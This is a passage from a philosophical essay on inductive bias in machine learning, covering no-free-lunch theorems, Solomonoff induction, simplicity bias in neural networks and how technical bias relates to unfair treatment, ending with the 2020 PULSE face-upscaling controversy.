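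Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the valid lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems is that no single function from data to conclusions does well in every situation where some such function does. A learner's bias makes it fail in some situations where success is possible.

### Learning guarantees

Researchers in learning theory have meanwhile proved that certain learners work well, apparently without assumptions about the target function. Their standard example is empirical risk minimisation, in which the learner returns the rule in its hypothesis class with the lowest "empirical risk", meaning the share of training examples that the rule gets wrong.

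The guarantee assumes that training examples and future cases are independent draws from the same source. A rule chosen in advance then has a training error that behaves like the result of an opinion poll, and is unlikely to be far from its true error. An inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits how unlikely. The chance that a rule looks better than it is by more than ε, on n examples, is at most

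e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 messages and ε = 0.07, this is about 1 in 18,000. But the learner picks the best-looking rule after seeing the results, and that rule may just have been lucky. With 40 rules to choose from, the chance that at least one looks more than seven percentage points too good is at most 40 times as high, or about 1 in 450.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a bound for the average over training samples, where |H| is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm:

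expected error of the chosen rule ≤ error of the best rule in the class + √(ln|H| / 2n).

For the 40 single-feature rules and 1,000 messages, the last term is about 0.043, so the learner's error is on average at most 4.3 percentage points above that of the best single-feature rule, whatever the source of the mail. If the class instead contains every possible rule on twenty features, the last term is about 19, and the bound is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. So a designer who wants a useful guarantee of this kind has to restrict the class in some way, much as Mitchell argued.

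This bound is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because it compares the learner only with the best rule in its class, and that rule may be terrible. Suppose we pick a target function at random from all the possible rules on twenty features. Each single-feature rule will then be wrong on close to half of the 1,048,576 kinds of message, and even the best of the 40 will be wrong on about 49.9%. The learner satisfies the guarantee by finding a rule about as good as that one, but the rule is barely better than guessing.

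Outside such a universe, the guarantee separates good learners from bad ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that a learner that returns the rule with the *most* errors on the training examples approaches the worst rule in the class as the examples accumulate. If the lottery rule is correct, this learner will soon return its reverse and be wrong about every message. With the same 40 rules and 1,000 messages, empirical risk minimisation can have an expected error at most 4.3 percentage points higher than this learner's, because both choose from the same class, but its error can be nearly 100 points lower. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write that it seems "an aberration" to call the two learners equally justified.

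One of Wolpert's two objections to guarantees of this type is that most of them measure error over all cases, including those in the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that including them often makes almost no difference. With forty yes/no features, all combinations equally common and fewer than a million examples, error over all cases differs from error over unseen cases by less than one in a million on average, because the learner will hardly ever meet the same case twice.

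His other objection is better. He calls the guarantees "backwards" because they fix the target function and average over possible training sets, whereas a person using a learner knows the training set and wants to find out about the target. In the earlier example, one single-feature rule fit all 30 labeled messages. Under uniform weighting, the chance of such a fit is about 1 in 27 million, but if it did happen, the rule would still be right on only half of the unseen cases. The guarantee limits how often a bad rule will fit the training data well. The user wants to know how likely it is that a rule that fits this well is bad, and for that they also need a prior.

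I think Wolpert is right about this, but the necessary prior can be very weak. The earlier calculation gave simple rules only 1% of the weight, and the same 30 labels led to odds of 270,000 to 1. A person therefore has to assume something before trusting a learner, though it might be enough to give a simple pattern a small probability.

### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think much of the puzzle comes from treating every learner as "data-only", meaning a fixed function from examples to a rule. Many standard methods are instead "model-dependent", meaning they take both examples and a model, which is an explicit statement of the assumptions to use. The model is the hypothesis class in empirical risk minimisation and the prior in Bayesian learning.

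On this view it makes no sense to ask whether empirical risk minimisation is a good learner in itself, because its bias depends on the class of rules it is given. With the 40 single-feature rules, it becomes a data-only learner with a strong bias, and the no-free-lunch theorems apply. The method can still be justified relative to the model, because it makes nearly the best use of whatever class the designer supplies. Cross-validation can be justified in the same way. A simple version takes n examples, trains m learners on half of them, and uses the other half to choose among the learners. Its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m / n), which is about 4.8 percentage points for ten candidates and 1,000 examples.

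The designer still has to defend the model, and can do so with facts about the subject, such as the chemistry of crystals or how springs stretch. Someone can then ask what justifies those facts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the questions may never end, but point out that they soon stop being about machine learning and become Hume's original problem, to which, on their account, the theorems add nothing.

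This defence works best for simple methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that some learners have no clear division between method and model. One is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the majority label of the most similar training cases. Deep neural networks are a harder case. A typical network can represent almost any continuous function, and that set of functions is far too large to express its inductive bias. Many settings of its connections fit the training data perfectly, and the standard training procedure tends to find relatively simple ones. The bias therefore comes from an interaction between network, procedure and task that nobody has written down in advance.

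Most arguments about neutral AI concern systems of this kind. Their designers can't simply point to a hypothesis class and defend it, as they could with a list of 40 spam rules, so Mitchell's request for explicit biases is hard to meet. That doesn't make all networks equally good. People can still test them on new cases, and the results are evidence about which one to use, assuming future cases will resemble the test cases.

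### From "all biased" to "equally biased"

Step 5 of the argument moves from the claim that all learning systems are biased to the claim that they are all equally biased. If "equally biased" means equally good or bad at getting the right answer, the no-free-lunch theorems support this only under uniform weighting. The lottery learner and the contrarian both have an inductive bias, but their expected accuracy was 92% and 8% respectively once simple rules received some extra weight. Wolpert wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming learners are equivalent in practice, and that some do better than others in the real world because the true distribution is not uniform.

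Even under uniform weighting, the equality concerns averages only. Imagine ten equally weighted situations in which learner B always scores 50%, while learner A scores 51% in nine and 41% in the tenth. Both average 50%, but A is better nine times out of ten. Wolpert's 2021 paper allows for patterns like this, and he counts such head-to-head differences among the "free lunches" that his theorems leave open. (Schurz's proposed solution to Hume's problem relies on free lunches of this sort.)

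The worst-case theorem doesn't support step 5 either. Even if every learner fails somewhere, one can fail in far more situations than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results that the philosopher Gordon Belot collected in 2021 on predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. For some standards of success in this setting, every learner has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other situations as well, so no learner is best.

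Alternatively, "equally biased" might mean that all learners have equally strong preferences. This is false for the spam filters already described, since one considers only six rules while another keeps all 256 and ranks them by simplicity. The zero-sum result of Montañez and colleagues does not make the preferences equal either, because an algorithm's biases can add up to zero whether or not it favours any target. Random sampling has a bias of zero towards each of four possible targets, while the algorithm in the example above had a bias of +0.45 towards one and −0.15 towards each of the other three.

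People who assert step 5 in a debate about AI usually have unfair bias or political slant in mind. The theorems are about error rates, which don't show who the errors harm or which party they help. Two spam filters could each lose 5% of good mail, one at random and the other only from supporters of one party. So even if uniform weighting were correct, equal error rates would not make two systems equally unfair or slanted.

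## The search for a learner with no standpoint, 1964 to 2026

According to step 3 of the argument, no AI has a view from nowhere. Nagel, who made the phrase famous, did not think any person had fully reached one either. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he described objectivity as a way of understanding in which a person steps back from their first view of something and forms a new conception that also explains that first view. For example, someone who feels that a metal railing is colder than the wooden bench beside it can learn that both have the same temperature and that metal draws heat from the hand faster. The new account explains the feeling, and a creature with no sense of touch could understand it.

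For Nagel, objectivity comes in degrees. One view is more objective than another if it depends less on the makeup and position of whoever holds it. He thought nobody could become fully objective, because a person who steps back from their own view still has a particular mind. He also thought that an objective view leaves out some facts, such as what an experience is like for the one who has it. If step 3 only means that no AI has become fully objective, it is equally true of every physicist.

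In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the historian of science Donna Haraway objected to the ideal of having no standpoint. She called the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick" that lets people avoid answering for where they stand. She argued that every view, including one through a microscope or from a satellite, comes from a body or device with its own powers and limits. She described walking with her dogs and wondering what the world is like for an animal with little colour vision and a very large part of its brain devoted to smell.

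Haraway rejected relativism, the idea that one view is as good as another, as a second way of claiming to have no standpoint. She held that objectivity comes from partial views whose holders acknowledge their position. Her argument therefore gives some support to step 3 but counts against step 5, that all systems are equally biased. Nagel and Haraway both think a view can improve, though they disagree about how, so it makes sense to ask which learner depends least on where it starts.

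### A mixture of every program

A learner that gives every logically possible rule the same weight learns nothing. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed giving some weight to every rule that a computer could follow, and more weight to those with short programs.

The learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each new symbol before it appears. In simplified form, a program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of typing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that the learner gives to a whole sequence x is then a weighted sum,

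ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that program i gives to x, and wᵢ is that program's weight.

A standard way to score such predictions is the log loss, −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. A predictor that gave it a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, one that gave it 1/4 loses two, and one that was certain of it loses nothing. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives the main guarantee in a single line. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x), and taking logarithms gives

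loss of the mixture − loss of program i ≤ −log₂ wᵢ.

For a program of 20 bits, the right-hand side is 20. Even over a million predictions, the mixture's total loss can never exceed that program's by more than 20 bits, which is the loss from guessing 20 symbols by tossing a coin. The bound assumes nothing about the source of the data, so it holds even if an opponent picks each symbol to increase the mixture's loss.

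This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. One of the programs in the mixture gives every symbol a probability of 1/2, and if that program is ten bits long, the mixture loses at most ten bits more than coin tossing on any sequence. On a run of 1,000 ones, coin tossing loses 1,000 bits, while the mixture loses at most ten if "always predict 1" is also a ten-bit program. But the mixture does slightly worse than coin tossing on sequences with no pattern, which are the great majority, so its average loss under uniform weighting is no lower than that of coin tossing.

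Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that this method could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction. The case for this is fairly strong, because the mixture rules out no pattern that a computer could produce, and it predicts a sequence well if any computable method does. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that induction might fail, but hoped to show that it succeeds wherever success is possible.

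### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the sequence records emeralds, with a 1 for each green stone and a 0 for each blue one, and miners have found 100 green ones before midnight. One program prints 1 forever, and another prints 1 until midnight and 0 afterwards. If the first takes 10 bits and the second 25, the mixture favours green emeralds tomorrow by 2¹⁵, or 32,768, to 1. In a language built around Goodman's "grue" and "bleen", the lengths could be reversed, and the mixture would then favour blue by the same odds, given the same 100 emeralds.

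Defenders of the approach point out that any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through a translator of fixed length. If the translator takes 200 bits, changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for a sequence by at most 200 bits, however long the sequence becomes. Sterkenburg replies that the order of the choices matters. The difference per symbol shrinks towards zero if we fix two languages and then let the sequence grow, but if we fix the sequence first, we can find languages that disagree about it by any amount. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend a version of Solomonoff's method but accept this point, noting that one can make a universal predictor treat sequences of any given finite length however one likes.

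Also, no computer can carry out the method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can produce this sequence, since it can run the predictor, but the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol and never learns the pattern. So no predictor that a computer can run will eventually learn every computable pattern.

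The mathematician Leonid Levin later reformulated the method so that a computer can approximate its predictions, but with no indication of how close the approximation is. Anyone who uses it must decide when to stop computing. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

An unreachable ideal can still be useful, as frictionless surfaces are in mechanics. Sterkenburg's more damaging criticism is that Solomonoff's theory supplies infinitely many ideals, one for each universal language, and no reason to prefer any of them. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of language and limit on running time, so describing a learner this way gives almost no information about it. He also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the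 ideal works, since the guarantee requires only that every program has some weight. He thinks all that remains is advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he would rather designers thought hard about their learner's bias.

This seems right, at least about neutrality. Solomonoff's learner has no built-in assumption specifically about emeralds, but its language makes some hypotheses about them more probable than others before it has any data on them.

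### Competing only with methods within reach

Schurz proposes meta-induction, in which a learner considers only accessible methods, those whose predictions it can observe, rather than every possible program. It uses each method's record to decide how far to rely on it. The learner does not have to assume that induction works, and it will follow a fortune-teller who has predicted better than the scientists.

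The simplest version imitates whichever method has done best so far, but Schurz notes that this is not always optimal. For example, one of two forecasters might be right exactly when the other is wrong, and whoever is ahead might keep failing until the other overtakes. Someone who follows the leader, and doesn't switch when the scores are tied, can then be wrong every day from the second day on, although each forecaster is right about half the time. Schurz therefore prefers a version that averages the predictions, with more weight on the methods that have been more successful.

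The bound for Solomonoff's mixture shows why averaging helps. If ten methods have equal weight, the mixture never does more than log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, worse than the best of them. Because the list is short, a computer can calculate the mixture if it can run all ten methods.

Wolpert objected with an example from his earlier work. Cross-validation picks the best performer from a set of candidate methods, while anti-cross-validation picks the worst. For every prior under which cross-validation does well, there is another under which anti-cross-validation does equally well. Schurz accepts this, but replies that cross-validation has no access to anti-cross-validation in this comparison. A meta-inductive learner with access to its opponent's predictions will approach the opponent's success wherever the opponent is best.

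Wolpert could then construct an opponent for the enlarged learner too. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the same regress for computable predictors in general. Adding an opponent to the mixture deals with that opponent, but the new mixture has another, and each addition takes more computing time. Schurz's guarantee is therefore always relative to a list of methods. The guarantee seems a good reason to use meta-induction, since nobody can use a method that is out of reach. But different people have different methods within reach, so the learner still has a standpoint.

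Schurz also explains how his learner can beat others in spite of the no-free-lunch theorems. Under uniform weighting, the infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run have a total probability of zero. But there are uncountably many of them, and Schurz argues that they are the only sequences on which an intelligent method has any chance of doing well. In the short run, his learner loses a little accuracy while it finds out which methods are good, but it does well in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in irregular ones.

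### The belief that large data replaces theory

Outside formal learning theory, some people have hoped that a learner with enough data would need no standpoint. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) traces this hope through journalism, science policy and philosophy. *Wired* magazine announced "the end of theory" in 2008. A 2019 report from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard use of machine learning in science as a search for hidden patterns that ignores where the data came from and what scientists already know. Some philosophers agree that machine learning works without theoretical assumptions about its subject, though several consider this a weakness because they think it leaves the models unable to explain anything.

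Andrews calls the aspiration the "theory-free ideal" and rejects it on grounds familiar from Hume and the no-free-lunch theorems. Andrews adds that data are never raw. A person needs a concept of a thing even to record several experiences as instances of it. Someone also has to decide what to measure, at what scale, and whether the results are categories or quantities.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is perhaps the most celebrated success of machine learning in science. Besides the list of amino acids that make up a protein, its designers gave it alignments of related sequences from other organisms, because amino acids that tend to change together in evolution may touch in the folded protein. They also gave it known structures of similar proteins and wrote loss functions that penalised impossible bond geometry.

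The contrasting case is a popular way of analysing gene activity in single cells. Researchers measure thousands of genes in up to millions of cells, compress the measurements in stages into a two-dimensional coloured plot, and look for clusters. Supporters recommend the procedure as driven by data and free of human preconceptions. When the biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it in 2021 on a shape they already knew, the plot obscured the shape and showed groupings that did not exist. The procedure relied on assumptions about which distances to preserve, but its users had not chosen those assumptions to suit a particular question.

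Two cases can't show that theory separates good uses of machine learning from bad ones, and reducing thousands of dimensions to two would distort most data whatever the researchers believed. Andrews also uses "theory" broadly, to mean any prior concept or domain knowledge. A learner needs some preference among rules, but a general preference for short programs is not a theory of proteins. Andrews goes too far in denying that inductive inference lies on a scale from theory-driven to data-driven, because a designer who supplies only a general preference has put less knowledge of the subject into the learner than AlphaFold's designers did. The case against learning with no assumptions is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on how broadly one defines theory.

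### Networks with less built-in structure

In image recognition, designers have moved a long way in this direction. Around 1999 they wrote by hand the features a program should look for. Later they used convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors everywhere in a picture, so a cat in one corner looks to the network much like a cat in another. Ebtekar and colleagues note that designs with still less built-in structure have largely replaced these networks. They cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that building programs to think the way people believe they think does not work in the long run.

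Such networks usually have far more adjustable numbers than training examples. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a well-known 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard collection of images with random ones. Popular networks learned the random labels almost perfectly. They could not do well on new images, because the random labels had no relation to the images. But the same networks classified new images well when trained on the correct labels.

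The experiment shows that these networks' hypothesis class rules out very little. A network that can match random labels can also match the correct labels on the training images while getting almost every other image wrong. So it must have an inductive bias that favors some perfectly fitting rules over others. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual techniques for keeping networks simple, and the networks did only slightly worse on new images.

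Part of this bias comes from the training procedure, as a small example shows. Suppose a courier charges £2 for a parcel that weighs 1 kilogram and is 1 metre long, and a program has to learn the rule

price = a × kilograms + b × metres.

Any a and b that add up to 2 fit this one parcel perfectly. The standard procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each number in proportion to its effect on the error. If both start at zero, they rise together and stop at a = b = 1. The program then predicts a price of £3 for a parcel of the same length that weighs 2 kilograms. If it had started at a = 2 and b = 0, it would already have fitted the first parcel, so it would have stayed there and predicted £4 for the second.

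Sterkenburg and colleagues report that, in linear models like this one, gradient descent from a suitable start, such as zero, provably finds the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares of the adjustable numbers. Many researchers describe this as a preference for simplicity and an instance of Occam's razor. Suppose the clerk now records length in decimetres, so that the first parcel is 10 units long. The solution with the smallest norm is then about a = 0.02 and b = 0.198, and the predicted price of the heavier parcel falls from £3 to £2.02, although the parcel and the procedure are the same. What counts as simple depends on the units, as it depended on the programming language in Solomonoff's method.

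Sterkenburg and colleagues see a gap in the explanation that neural networks work because they prefer simple rules. Older learning guarantees depend on the size of a hypothesis class, whereas this explanation relies on the simplicity of individual rules, and they know of no comparable theorem that connects a single rule's simplicity to success on new cases. The explanation assumes that rules that are simple in this particular sense suit the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who trace the preference to a standard component of networks and find it close to ideal for images but less suitable for data in tables.

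Some of a network's bias is present before any training, in how its adjustable numbers determine the rule it computes. Sterkenburg's chapter on Solomonoff describes a study by Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), who set these numbers at random and found that simple rules, as measured by a common compression method, turned up far more often than complex ones. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite findings that networks generalise well even when researchers choose the numbers by random search instead of gradient descent. Designers have removed many of their explicit assumptions about images, but the learner is still biased, in ways that are harder to state than those assumptions were.

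### Learning from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues ask what could justify such preferences. Their main example is an unknown function that maps each of the 19 whole numbers from 0 to 18 to one of the same 19 numbers. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers.

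Most people would guess the function f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits equally well, because the added product is zero at all three observed points. The arithmetic goes round a clock with 19 hours, and f₂ sends 0 to 9.

f₁ belongs to a small class, the straight lines, which has 361 members because each of the two coefficients can take 19 values. f₂ belongs to a class of the same size, the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. The usual guarantees depend on the size of a class, so they are the same for f₁ and f₂.

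One objection to the second class is that its inventors chose the terms x³ − 4x² after seeing the data. This matters because the guarantees hold only for a class chosen in advance. Three random observations will fall on a straight line only one time in 19, so if someone committed to straight lines beforehand, the fit is some evidence. The same would be true for someone who had committed to the strange class, and the guarantees don't explain why nobody would do that.

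Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success with straight lines does not explain why people prefer them. They call their argument a meta-no-free-lunch result. Suppose a learner faces a series of problems and sees the complete correct function after each one. If every possible function is given a number, the series becomes a list of numbers, and predicting the next function means predicting the next number, which is the original problem again. Among all the ways the series could continue, every function comes next equally often, whatever came before.

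They apply this to a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population carries one function, and it survives the day if its function gives the right answer for that day's number. The right answer is always the number itself. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is correct on those three numbers. If the original population contained all functions equally, one survivor in 19 will survive a fourth day with a new number. Selection has removed many creatures without making the rest any better at new problems.

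The result has the same limits as the theorem it extends. It shows that past success can't be the ultimate justification for a bias, not that learning to learn fails in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution began with a population that was far from uniform, because molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

In their own answer, Ebtekar and colleagues develop Schurz's idea of accessibility. They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. Giving someone *Hamlet* may require sending the whole text, but a short download command is enough if they have the internet, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough if they know the play by heart. An "information vantage point" is everything a learner can consult in this way. Ebtekar and colleagues represent it as a computer with access to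 a fixed store of data q, such as a snapshot of the web. They then apply Solomonoff's method to programs that can consult q.

This partly solves the problem of language. If a useful language is already in the store, a program needs only a short pointer to it. The approach also explains what is odd about f₂. A short program can settle on f₁ after the first observation, but to pick out f₂ before all three observations have been made, a programmer would have to build in information equivalent to the observations themselves.

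The main theorem compares this learner, written M^q, with any rival predictor whose code is p, on any data x:

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x, given q) + c.

Here I(p : x, given q) is the information about x that the rival's code contains and the store lacks, and c is a constant that depends only on the underlying computer. For example, a rival whose code lists the results of the next 100 coin tosses can finish about 100 bits ahead, but one with a far longer code unrelated to the tosses can get ahead by at most a constant. This improves on Solomonoff's bound, which allows a rival a larger lead simply because its program is long. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no small program can create the missing information.

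The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If nothing in the store is relevant to the data, the learner may do badly, and so will every realistic rival. The learner is also incomputable, like Solomonoff's original. The theorem sets no limit on running time, so a pattern that would take a billion years to find counts the same as one that could be found quickly.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that leading AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, but they call the evidence preliminary. This evidence includes the bias towards simple rules in networks with random settings, and networks that other researchers trained on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction. They note that such training does not determine how a network behaves on new inputs, so its success must depend partly on a bias it had before training. They leave open whether that bias extends to short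 programs in general. Sterkenburg's objection applies here too, since almost any method approximates the ideal for some choice of computer and store. The claim would be more informative if someone specified the store for a particular system and then predicted that system's mistakes.

In the dispute over neutrality, the proposal is on Haraway's side. It came from a search for the best possible general learner, yet the learner it describes has a vantage point by definition. An engineer determines what the learner can consult, and whatever is easy to retrieve from that store counts as simple. A few words are enough to point to a play that everyone has digitised, but a play that survives only in a single unscanned manuscript has no short pointer. Enlarging the store does not remove the vantage point. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page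 books, which would be useless to a learner because directions to a book would be as long as the book.

### What step 3 could mean

If a view from nowhere means a view with no assumptions, step 3 is true and follows directly from step 1. Even Solomonoff's mixture needs a language. But step 3 then also applies to people and scientific instruments, and it doesn't establish how much any particular system's assumptions matter.

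A learner can also have assumptions that are weak, or that evidence can overturn. This is closer to Nagel's idea of objectivity as a matter of degree, and learners differ widely in how far they achieve it. The spam filter limited to six rules can never learn a seventh. Solomonoff's mixture can recover from a bad start, because it gives every computable pattern some weight. A preference of 32,768 to 1 disappears after 15 observations that are each twice as likely under the rival hypothesis. Sterkenburg's chapter includes a more general result. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions of a mixture over all such processes will almost certainly approach the true probabilities, whatever positive weights it started with. Two such learners with different starting weights would therefore end up agreeing. No computable approximation has this guarantee for every such process, but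 some real learners are still much easier to correct than others.

Weaker assumptions do not always make a better learner. The filter with the weakest assumptions, which gave all 256 rules equal weight, learned nothing about new messages, while AlphaFold's designers succeeded with strong assumptions that they had reason to believe. A learner whose designers have stated and tested its strong assumptions may deserve more trust than one with weaker assumptions that nobody can describe.

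Impartiality between people is a separate matter. Nagel connected it with objectivity in ethics, where stepping back means recognising oneself as one person among many, whose pain matters no more than anyone else's. A system can be impartial in this way and still have a strong inductive bias. The courier's program assumes that price is a linear function of weight and length, and its prediction changes with the units, but it quotes the same price to everyone who brings in the same parcel. A system can also have very little inductive bias and be used unfairly. Solomonoff's predictor makes about the weakest assumptions possible, but a landlord who used it to identify and reject applicants who would complain about damp would still be treating them unfairly.

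Someone could object that charging by weight and length is unfair, perhaps to people who have to send heavy medical equipment. To answer, the courier would have to say which differences between customers justify a different price. Neither the weights on programs nor the no-free-lunch theorems settle that question. Step 4, that no AI is morally or politically neutral, therefore doesn't follow from step 3 without a further premise about how systems treat people.

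## How technical bias relates to unfair treatment, 1996 to 2026

Relating a learner's inductive bias to how people are treated requires first distinguishing the two. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum did this early on in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). As Stinson explains, they set aside the neutral technical senses of "bias" and reserved "bias of moral import" for unfair discrimination. By their definition, a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds, and it is biased only if it does so systematically.

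An error must meet both conditions to count as bias. A payroll program that rounds everyone's wages down by a penny makes a systematic error, but it doesn't favour anyone. If a program crashes once and loses one applicant's form, that person may miss out on a job, but the error isn't systematic.

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted unfair bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes. Technical bias comes from features of the technology, such as a screen too small to show every option. Emergent bias appears when the users differ from the people the designers had in mind, for example when a system gives written instructions to people who can't read. Stinson finds these categories too coarse and tests them on Street Bump, a smartphone app that reported bumps in the road to help a city decide where to send repair crews. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more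 smartphones, so they reported more bumps. The resulting bias could be preexisting, technical or emergent, depending on which part of the story one stresses. Stinson would rather ask separately where in the system the bias occurs and who, if anyone, is to blame for it.

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias more broadly, as deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, moral, legal or something else, and the same thing can meet one standard and violate another. The paper cites American figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population. Whether either deviation is a moral problem depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and on how the actual distribution came about.

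They also argue that it is sometimes right to deviate from a statistical standard on purpose, and give the example of a program that helps to allocate healthcare. Suppose doctors have referred 20% of patients from a rich district to a specialist, but only 10% of equally ill patients from a poor one. A program trained on the real records will predict the lower rate for the poor district and help to keep it low. If the developers alter the records so that both districts have a rate of 20%, the program will overestimate the poor district's past referral rate by ten percentage points, but the developers intend this error because it removes a moral bias.

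Like Waters and Honenberger, Danks and London want anyone who alleges bias to name the standard. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* adds that people who call an algorithm biased in policy or activism are often demanding that others fix it, compensate its victims or stop using it, and that such demands must be justified to the public they are imposed on. It objects in particular to imposing egalitarian accounts of bias in this way. This disagreement is about which moral standard to use, and facts about inductive bias can't settle it.

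### A blurred photograph of Barack Obama

In June 2020 AI researchers argued in public about where unfair bias comes from. The argument began over PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one.

Enlarging a blurred picture of a face is an unusually clear case of underdetermination, because an enormous number of different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred picture. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) enlarged pictures of 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, so each original pixel became 4,096 new ones. PULSE searches for a realistic face that matches the blurred picture when shrunk, and doesn't try to recover the person in the photograph. It uses StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers, which Nvidia researchers had trained on photographs from Flickr. PULSE starts from a random list, shrinks the face that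 StyleGAN produces, compares it with the blurred picture, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the mismatch. After a hundred such steps it has usually found a face that fits.

On 20 June a Twitter user posted an image of a white man that PULSE had generated from a pixelated but easily recognisable picture of Barack Obama. VentureBeat reported that PULSE also gave the actor Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and made the boxer Muhammad Ali white.

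Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the training faces were mostly white and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, answered that he couldn't reduce the harms to dataset bias and should listen to scholars from the affected communities. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected these exchanges.

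LeCun said he had never claimed that data were the only cause. In a thread the next day, he listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. He still thought that data had become the main cause. He argued that engineers used to introduce biases when they designed features by hand, whereas modern networks learn their features from raw inputs.

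The computer scientist Charles Isbell was puzzled that anyone would overlook the inductive biases that learning algorithms have beyond any bias in the data. LeCun answered that he wasn't talking about inductive bias in that sense. He wrote that choosing one standard kind of network over another won't make a system "intrinsically biased towards people of certain types".

Gebru soon withdrew from the exchange. Much of the discussion that followed was about manners, because LeCun had addressed 17 tweets to an expert on the subject and ended by asking for a less emotional discussion. On 30 June, Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) reported that he had left the site.

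The evidence about PULSE itself mostly favours LeCun. Menon and colleagues revised their paper and tested several explanations, including that PULSE is worse at matching blurred pictures of people of colour. They ran it on 100 faces from each of seven racial groups in a more balanced collection, and it found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic faces. White faces had the second-lowest rate, so difficulty finding a match can't be the main explanation. PULSE also searches only lists of numbers at a set distance from zero, which helps to keep the faces realistic. Menon and colleagues report that neither changing this distance nor restarting the search from many random points seemed to have an effect. When they loosened StyleGAN's own limits further, they mostly got unrealistic faces or pictures that weren't faces.

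That left StyleGAN. Menon and colleagues cite other researchers' analysis of its output, which found that 72.6% of the generated faces were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. Suppose a blurred picture fits white and Black faces equally well. If PULSE picked among matching faces in proportion to how often StyleGAN generates them, it would return a white face about seven times as often as a Black one.

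The artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge that he got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture and the same StyleGAN by changing the search, partly by starting it from different random points. His account conflicts with the restart test by Menon and colleagues, who give no figures for it. Klingemann warned against judging an algorithm from a few samples, and that warning also applies to his own samples.

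If new training photographs would change the faces, as in LeCun's thought experiment about Senegal, then the photographs are a cause. But a different learner might still have produced different faces from the old photographs. Menon and colleagues point out that generators of StyleGAN's type need not cover the whole range of their training data, and that this may have worsened an imbalance in the data.

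The mathematician El Mahdi El Mhamdi tried to show the learner's contribution by changing the penalty for errors. He tweeted that a system trained on the whole American population to minimise the average squared error will make almost everyone look white, but that minimising the average absolute error might make more people look Black. He probably had the two effects reversed. Suppose ten sharp faces fit a blurred picture equally well, eight with a skin brightness of 0.8 and two with 0.3. The mean, 0.7, minimises the average squared error. The median, 0.8, minimises the average absolute error, and it would be the same without the two darker faces. El Mhamdi's general point still holds, because the same ten faces lead to different guesses under the two penalties.

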